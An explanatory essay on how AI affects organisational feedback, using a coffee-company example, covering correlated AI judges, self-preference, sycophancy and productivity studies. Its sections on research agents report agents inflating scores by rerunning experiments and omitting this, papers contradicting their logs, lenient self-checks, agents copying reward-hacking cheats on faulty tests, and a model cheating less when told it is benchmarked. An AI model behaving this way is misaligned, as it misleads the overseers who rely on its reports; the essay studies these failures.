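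The size of these effects in a real hospital depends on how closely doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works. Measuring them requires a record of who received treatment, because accuracy figures alone would make the useful model look worthless and the harmful one look excellent.

### Models that learn from AI output

A related loop affects the data used to train AI models. Models learn largely from text and images made by people, but as AI output spreads, later models may train on the output of earlier ones. The degradation that can result over several generations is called model collapse.

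Suppose the coffee company surveys 100 customers, one of whom drinks only decaf. It builds a model from the survey, uses the model to generate 100 imaginary customers, trains a second model on those alone, and repeats the process. The first model gives each imaginary customer a 1% chance of drinking only decaf, so the chance that none of the hundred does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, neither the second model nor any later one will generate a customer who drinks only decaf. Rare cases tend to disappear first because each sample is more likely to miss them.

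Estimated averages also drift. If customers' spending has a standard deviation of σ and each batch contains n customers, the first model's estimate of average spending has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Each later generation keeps the previous error and adds a new one of the same expected size, so after T generations the expected squared error is Tσ²/n.

The main reply is that developers don't have to throw the original data away. Suppose that each new model trains on the real survey and all the imaginary customers so far. The batch added in generation t is then only 1/t of the data, so its random error adds only σ²/(nt²), and the total is

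(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²).

The expected squared error never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 generations, it is about 1.6 times that of the first model, compared with 100 times if the company discards the old data. The decaf drinker also stays in the data. Large AI models are far more complicated than an average, but the calculation shows why collapse is much less likely when new data is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

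Keeping the original data stops random errors from accumulating, but it doesn't correct a systematic error in that data. If the survey reached mostly large offices, every later model will have the same bias. An old survey also can't show how customers' tastes have changed since. The company needs new evidence from real customers for that, and a way to tell their reviews from ones an AI wrote.

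## What changes when AI does the judging?

In 1988, Levitt and March warned that computers could make it harder for organisations to learn. Software was making it easy to look up a routine and get the same one every time, a reliability they called "a mixed blessing". When people search in older, less orderly ways, they casually check what they find, and their mistakes sometimes serve as useful experiments. At the coffee company, a technician who asks a colleague how to clean a valve might hear that the manual is out of date. Another might misremember the procedure and discover a quicker one. Neither happens if both technicians ask a software assistant that repeats the manual.

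Levitt and March had in mind expert systems, which apply stored rules. Today's AI models also help judge an organisation's results and plans. If one model replaces twenty human supervisors, who make partly different mistakes, it can make the same mistake everywhere.

### Why a second opinion may add nothing

Suppose one in ten of the coffee company's new product ideas is good. An AI judge, meaning a model used to grade work, accepts 90% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it accepts 90 good and 270 bad, so only 25% of those it accepts are good. The company then adds a second judge with the same accuracy and develops only the ideas that pass both.

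| Second judge's errors | Good ideas that pass both | Bad ideas that pass both | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first judge's | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 86 | 176 | 33% |
| Identical to the first judge's | 90 | 270 | 25% |

If the errors are identical, every product now has two approvals instead of one, which will probably make the managers more confident but gives them no new evidence. Even a correlation of 0.5 between the errors removes about two thirds of the benefit of the second approval.

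The same arithmetic applies when a model grades its own work. If a model discards the ideas it rates poorly and proposes the rest, it has already judged its proposals once. If the company then uses the same model to grade them, the model is likely to approve the bad ones for the same reason it proposed them. This is a shared error, a mistake that the maker and the checker of a piece of work both make for the same reason.

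A formula shows how much a larger panel is worth. Suppose n judges score a piece of work, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Adding judges averages out the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1.7. Similarly, Levitt and March noticed that when organisations pool experiences that aren't independent, people overestimate how much evidence supports the lesson.

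### How similar are AI judges' mistakes?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses this formula to measure how much AI judges' errors overlap. Each judge picked the better of two answers, and a choice counted as an error if it differed from a trusted answer key. One panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

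Another panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Ignoring this overlap can lead a company to act on noise. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote by the ten small judges as independent, they found a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a more suitable test did not.

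However, errors in the answer key could account for much of the overlap among the leading models. When an answer in the key is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. If 5% of the key were wrong, three judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of 0.56, the same as the observed value. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the key barely affected the correlation among the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence about judges who are rarely wrong.

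*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Hossain and colleagues also found more overlap between accurate models, but in their tests the errors of leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of models from the same company. Checking one model's judgement with another supplier's model may therefore help less than a manager would expect.

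A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and specialised "decision models" score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. This could be because the models had similar training, because the criteria left some conventions unstated, or because the human raters who supplied the correct scores disagreed with each other. The study could not separate these causes.

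Independence also matters less than accuracy when the judges differ widely in quality. On 400 of the comparisons, five small models counted as 2.8 independent judges, twice the figure for the three leading models, but their majority verdict was right 71% of the time, against 93% for the leading models. The coffee company should prefer the three leading models, but it shouldn't treat their agreement as three separate confirmations.

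### Do AI judges favour their own work?

AI judges often rate their own output too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names would not have solved the problem, because the bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see which model had written each answer. The study suggests that judges favoured the kind of answer they would give themselves, whether or not they recognised it as their own. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the bias.

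An AI judge's preference for its own answers can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the image-reading models it tested. When models based on Alibaba's Qwen judged one another, the judge also favoured the other model in nine of the twelve pairings. But the bias varies greatly, and some judges have the opposite bias. In the comparisons reported in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

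An AI judge that prefers its own answer may be right, because a good model can both write better answers and recognise them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty in the research. Some studies address it by using tasks with verifiable answers, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares different judges' rankings of the same answer.

Even a modest bias can create a self-reinforcing error. Suppose the coffee company's staff and an AI model write sales emails that all deserve 7 out of 10. A related model grades them and gives the AI's emails an extra point. When the AI writes 20% of the emails, the average grade is 7.2. The managers see that the AI's emails score higher, so they let it write 80% of them, and the average rises to 7.8. The policy appears to have worked, although the emails are no better.

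### When the adviser agrees with the manager

AI models also tend to agree with the people who consult them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) summarises research which found that models give more favourable feedback on work when users say it is their own. Levitt and March warned that part of what an organisation learns from others is probably an "echo of its own previous knowledge". Similarly, a manager who asks an agreeable model about a favourite plan may only hear their own opinion repeated.

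As with the Horizon convictions, approval is evidence that a plan is good only if bad plans are less likely to get it than good ones. Suppose a manager thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good. If a colleague who approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones approves it, the chance rises to 75%. If the approval comes instead from an adviser that approves 95% of good plans and 75% of bad ones, the chance rises only to 56%. A manager who gives both approvals the same weight will be far too confident in the adviser's.

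*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When given 2,000 accounts of personal disputes in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an agreeable version or a more critical one. People who used the agreeable version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the critical one. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A developer that trains its models on such ratings could therefore make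 them more agreeable. This risk became concrete in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

These participants were discussing private quarrels, whereas a manager asking about a business plan may have colleagues who disagree and results to compare it with. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *SWAY* (2026) cites work by Batista and Griffiths in which agreeable models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI at work, describes a more encouraging experiment with 1,500 people and 30 economic decisions. A measurably sycophantic model still made people's decisions more accurate where there was an objective answer, and it brought people with opposite initial views closer together. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic,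 people's views converged less and they found the model less useful.

A model may also change its answer for reasons other than flattery. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines the effect of a model's uncertainty on how readily it conforms. A model that is unsure may have good reason to give weight to a user who seems to know. But a justified change and a flattering one can look the same to a manager.

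### Can people tell whether AI is helping?

An organisation also has to judge the AI itself, and a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, suggests that even skilled users can misjudge its effect on their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

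This result is weak evidence about current AI tools, but it is useful evidence about perception. The programmers had recorded the working times themselves, yet overall they were wrong about the direction of the effect. Each did about 15 tasks, and no task was done both with and without AI, so an individual could hardly have detected a 19% difference. That explains why the programmers were uncertain, but not why their average estimate was about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI. They may have kept believing what they had expected. Experts in economics and machine learning made the same mistake, forecasting time savings of 39% and 38%.

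Newer tools probably do speed programmers up, although METR has had trouble measuring by how much. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new recruits. Both margins of error included no effect. More programmers refused to take part than in the first trial because they didn't want to work without AI, although lower pay probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

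People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers could be correct, since people may use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

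Later in 2026, METR tried methods that rely less on impressions. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone the same programming problem. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it, but the result can't show how much faster people work with either model than with no AI.

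METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test results.

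Self-reports may have become more accurate as the tools have improved. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speed-up. She calculates that researchers might need to work about ten times faster to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. She calls this figure very uncertain, but it shows that a large personal speed-up can produce a much smaller gain for the company.

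Measures of activity can mislead for a similar reason. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. A company that counted code could see a gain six times as large as one that counted releases. Chen and Stratton (2026) found one cause of the gap in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision.

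Some estimates of AI's benefits come from AI judges. Epoch AI, a research group, used them to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. It calls the estimates noisy and says they give an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

### Where AI improves feedback

Despite these problems, AI can greatly improve feedback by checking work that nobody would otherwise look at. Suppose the coffee company's salespeople make 5,000 calls a month and give customers false information about cancellation fees in ten of them. If supervisors listen to 50 calls at random, they have only about a 10% chance of hearing any of the ten. If an AI model flags 80% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 2% of the others, supervisors get a list of about 108 calls that includes eight of the ten. If they listen to 50 calls at random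 from that list, they should find about four.

More than nine in ten of the model's flags are wrong, but the model is still useful because the supervisors can listen to the recordings and decide for themselves. They would also need to hear some unflagged calls to find out what it misses.

Consistency is useful too. If some supervisors grade strictly and others generously, a team's average depends partly on who listened to its calls. An AI judge that gives every call one point too many still compares the teams correctly, because the extra point cancels out. The comparison between teams fails only if the judge's error differs between them, for example because one team uses more AI-written scripts. Comparisons over time can also fail if the company switches to a new version of the model and compares its grades with the old ones.

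Advice from AI can spread good methods through an organisation. Riva and colleagues describe how 5,172 customer-support staff were given an AI assistant trained partly on the work of top performers. Staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30% more. The most skilled worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Staff kept part of their gains when the assistant was out of service, which suggests they had learned from it.

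Other workers may lose skills they need to check an AI system. Riva and colleagues cite a study of doctors who began routinely using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study can't show that AI caused the decline, but a hospital that tracked only AI-assisted colonoscopies would have missed it.

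## How reliable is the feedback from AI research agents?

Unlike an AI judge, an AI research agent does the work it evaluates. It is a language model that plans experiments, runs them, interprets the results and writes them up with little human help, so it carries out most of the learning loop. The people who set the task may see only its report, and if the report makes a useless method look good, they may have no other result to compare it with. In 2026 several groups compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done.

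### Repeating an experiment until it looks good

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access. They had to improve on a strong existing method for the last stage of a language model's training. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

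On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. However, it slowed training, and some of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. The part within scope achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the researchers compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Suppose a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points too high, and the best of a hundred 2.5. Picking the best run makes the expected error grow as runs are added, whereas averaging them would have reduced it.

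The models' working notes show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Owen and Bye note that nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, but the omissions would have misled a reader.

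GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method without naming it. Anyone who trusted its report would have mistaken a remembered result for a discovery. The percentages come from a single task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused.

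### Papers that don't match the work behind them

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more subjects. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each one, they had the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, with no time limit.

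None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which compares a paper's claims with its code and logs. In 90 papers, the method described did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as computed results.

A paper failed if it missed a single integrity criterion. The pass rates imply that 104 papers would have failed even if they had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria.

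Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four off the list its software used to launch them. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but gave it the same incomplete list. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in later reviews.

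The grading is open to a similar objection. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers and was also the best-performing agent, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. AI judges often favour their own work, which may explain part of Astra's lead. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, reports that the judge graded each paper four times and had to cite evidence for its verdicts. Repeated grading removes occasional lapses but not a consistent preference. Requiring evidence helps more because other people can check it.

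The benchmark has no human comparison group, and human research also contains errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, reports an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The audit found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, although the results of 85% could be reproduced from the code. Some of the articles must therefore have had reproducible results that were affected by faulty code.

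Newer models may be more honest, but tests can exaggerate the improvement. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick experiment and presents the results as tentative. On one task, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. On other tasks it rarely cheated openly, but it sometimes said it had used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution was really doing. The newest models also still fall short on quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from work at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

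### Honest numbers and bad conclusions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a better account of agents' honesty. The researchers took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. People who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

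The researchers reviewed the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a helper model misreported a result, and the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught each mistake.

This is hard to reconcile with *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check. Some of the difference comes from how the studies defined a failure. Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its records, while the other study looked for misrepresentation that made a result look more impressive.

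The task probably matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which inflated its score in Epoch AI's test, also attempted one of the two questions here. This time it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Epoch AI had given it a number to beat, whereas these researchers asked it for a good paper. Two runs can't establish that numerical goals make agents less honest, but testing this would take few resources.

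Accurate numbers didn't lead to sound conclusions. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model's data differs from the data the model was built for. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Such a failure may be only weak evidence against a method. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the method works falls only to 42%. If the experiment had been large enough to detect a real effect 95% of the time, the chance would have fallen to 5%. An agent that writes "this doesn't work" in both cases fails to record how strong the evidence was. The two agents gave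 up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, which is the hot stove effect within one project.

AI reviewers repeatedly warned the agents about problems in their papers. The agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. But its usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the reviewing model could distinguish poor work from good or would have rejected any paper.

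The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The faults were plain enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome, but two papers are a small sample.

### Agents that ran each other's code

The largest of these studies suggests that agents can check research well if they do more than read it. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes how Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues at the research site alphaXiv and many universities let 936 agents work in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, and the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

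In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 AI research agents publicly revised their own claims before publication. Negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. When agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This suggests that the copying and arithmetic were reliable, but a flawed experiment could pass the same check because its output files would also match its paper.

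The journal's referees, which read only the text, were much less useful. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection therefore multiplied the odds of that flaw by only 11/10, or 1.1.

When the referees stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the instructions gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent inspected its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7%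 to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Later a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The criticisms were therefore informative, but the editor had to test them to find out which were right.

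Agents did worst at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake Nguyen had complained about. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many agents ran on the same few model families and had the same blind spots.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. The evidence for their rigour is weaker than this suggests. On a ten-point scale for rigour, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies about two points higher than matched human papers. But the models read only the text, and the same study had found that all 21 versions of text-only AI judges failed a basic test involving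 text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. In the other 34 laboratories, the agents' papers did not differ significantly from human papers.

### Errors that aren't there

An AI checker can also corrupt feedback by finding fault with good work. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined how it had done so. The audit screened about 50,000 papers, but mostly for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, which is high enough to raise doubts about the checker.

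Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check a few of the errors the AI audit claimed to have found in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a statement that a paper's simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and depended on one calibration method that specialists generally avoid relying on. A few examples can't show what share of the audit's 872 claims are wrong, but they do show that someone competent has to check the claims before the total can be treated as a count of errors. Durrett complains that experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI.

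AI did better in one small trial in mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used it to check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez works in the areas the papers cover and could settle each case by following the argument, whereas Torrey had to judge whether a claim was fair given uncertain measurements.

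This kind of checking may already be improving new work. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) searched for counterexamples to results in mathematics papers posted online. It found major problems in about 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026, and in about 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, but a drop this large would be unlikely to occur by chance. One explanation is that mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. However, if authors and auditors use similar models, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that neither model can find, and the papers will appear to have fewer errors than they do.

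An organisation that relies on an AI reviewer needs to know how often the reviewer misses real errors and how often it reports errors that don't exist. Torres describes a test with 357 errors that researchers had planted in real astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The choice of model alone changed the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Torres also reports an experiment in which one change to an AI reviewer's instructions more than quadrupled its acceptance rate on the same published papers.

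### What a computer-checked proof settles

Agents do far better when a task comes with a dependable score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research problems. The models designed the experiments, and a separate agent wrote the code. To reach the same score as the best human expert, Claude Opus 5.5 used about 43% as much computing on experiments (uncertainty range 23% to 87%). The researchers had already chosen each problem and its measure of success, so the model did not have to.

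A proof checker such as Lean can give mathematics a stricter check than any score. It is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from fixed rules. The check is independent because the things that mislead a language model, such as a half-remembered theorem, do not affect it. Repeated attempts also do no harm. Keeping the best of many runs inflated the result in Epoch AI's test, but a proof that passes the checker is equally valid however many attempts came before it.

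Most sciences have no automatic way to test a prediction. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that someone has to make a protein in a laboratory to test a prediction about its function. In a survey of 637 scientists that Hall describes, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

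Even in mathematics, the checker confirms only that the formal statement is true, not that it matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants a theorem about efficient delivery schedules, but a mistake in the formal definition means that no schedule can count as efficient. Any claim about all efficient schedules can then be proved, including that they cost nothing, because there are no counterexamples. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports a less extreme mismatch in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, where the theorem in the text differed from the version that the computer checked.

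A perfectly translated theorem can still address the wrong problem. Suppose the coffee company asks for the shortest route past all its customers, and an agent supplies one with a checked proof that no shorter route exists. If most customers need their coffee before nine and the route reaches them later, the company can't use it. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal this, because the delivery deadlines were never part of the problem.

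Choosing the next question also takes understanding, which a verified proof doesn't necessarily provide. Torres describes the GRH Polymath project, a group of mathematicians trying to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

### Which errors reach later work?

An agent's mistake matters more if other agents build on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 17 experiments on cheating. Agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were not allowed to tailor code to the tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

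GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Part of that gap may exist because teams with a cheat on record had problems where cheating was easy. But when Vaid planted the cheats, a single accepted one still raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% was itself a reaction to feedback, since agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, but in 4 of 68 when they had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to read.

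Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the earlier cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

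The habit of cheating carried over less easily to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents where no submission carried a label, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem.

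Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The other studies contain errors that could mislead later work, but they observed much less of this happening:

| Error | Possible later effect | What researchers observed |
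|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a faulty test | Other agents copy it | Vaid: wide spread on the same task, less on new ones |
| A completeness check with missing items | Later reviews rely on it | Lee and colleagues: one agent did so within its own project |
| Rejecting an idea after a weak test | Nobody tries it again | *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*: agents did not return to such ideas within a project |
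| A score inflated by reruns | Others adopt a useless method | Owen and Bye: none, because people checked the results first |
| A false report of an error | Readers distrust a sound paper | Durrett: the audit spread online and experts spent time answering it |

None of these studies followed a false finding from one agent's paper into another research project. The alphaXiv experiment came closest to providing the conditions for this, but Maier reports that its chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce, so errors had little opportunity to build up. In separate trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader, which would make a wrongly high score more influential.

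People may also have less time to intervene as output grows. According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), an automated system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or more than ten a day, at about $1,040 each. A scientist who needed a full day to rerun the code behind one paper would fall behind by at least nine papers every day.

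## Could an AI lab become confidently wrong, and for how long?

A lab whose AI agents write papers faster than people can check them still has to decide which results to build on. It could do this carefully, with thousands of tests, and still grow more confident in a mistake. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. A lab steers by evaluations, which are tests of what its models can do and how they behave.
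2. AI models increasingly produce or grade those evaluations.
3. The models that do the work and the models that grade it make some of the same errors.
4. Training, funding and promotion reward errors that look like success.
5. The lab acts on its results faster than anyone independent can correct them.

If all five premises hold for the same error, the lab's own feedback will favour it, and the lab will have built on it before a check arrives. Each premise has some evidence, but none of the best-documented incidents at AI labs clearly shows all five together.

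### Good results against a bad feeling

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a chat model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

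The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable results, and OpenAI released the update.

The users' approval was weak evidence, because people may like a flattering model at least as much as a good one. Suppose 5% of updates make a model too flattering. Suppose also that trial users approve of 95% of these updates and 90% of the others, while expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the others. The users' approval then barely changes the odds that an update is too flattering, but the testers' unease multiplies them by six. Together they raise the chance from 5% to 25%. Three in four such warnings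 would still be false alarms, so managers could easily get into the habit of overruling them. But a one-in-four chance would justify a short delay to test for flattery.

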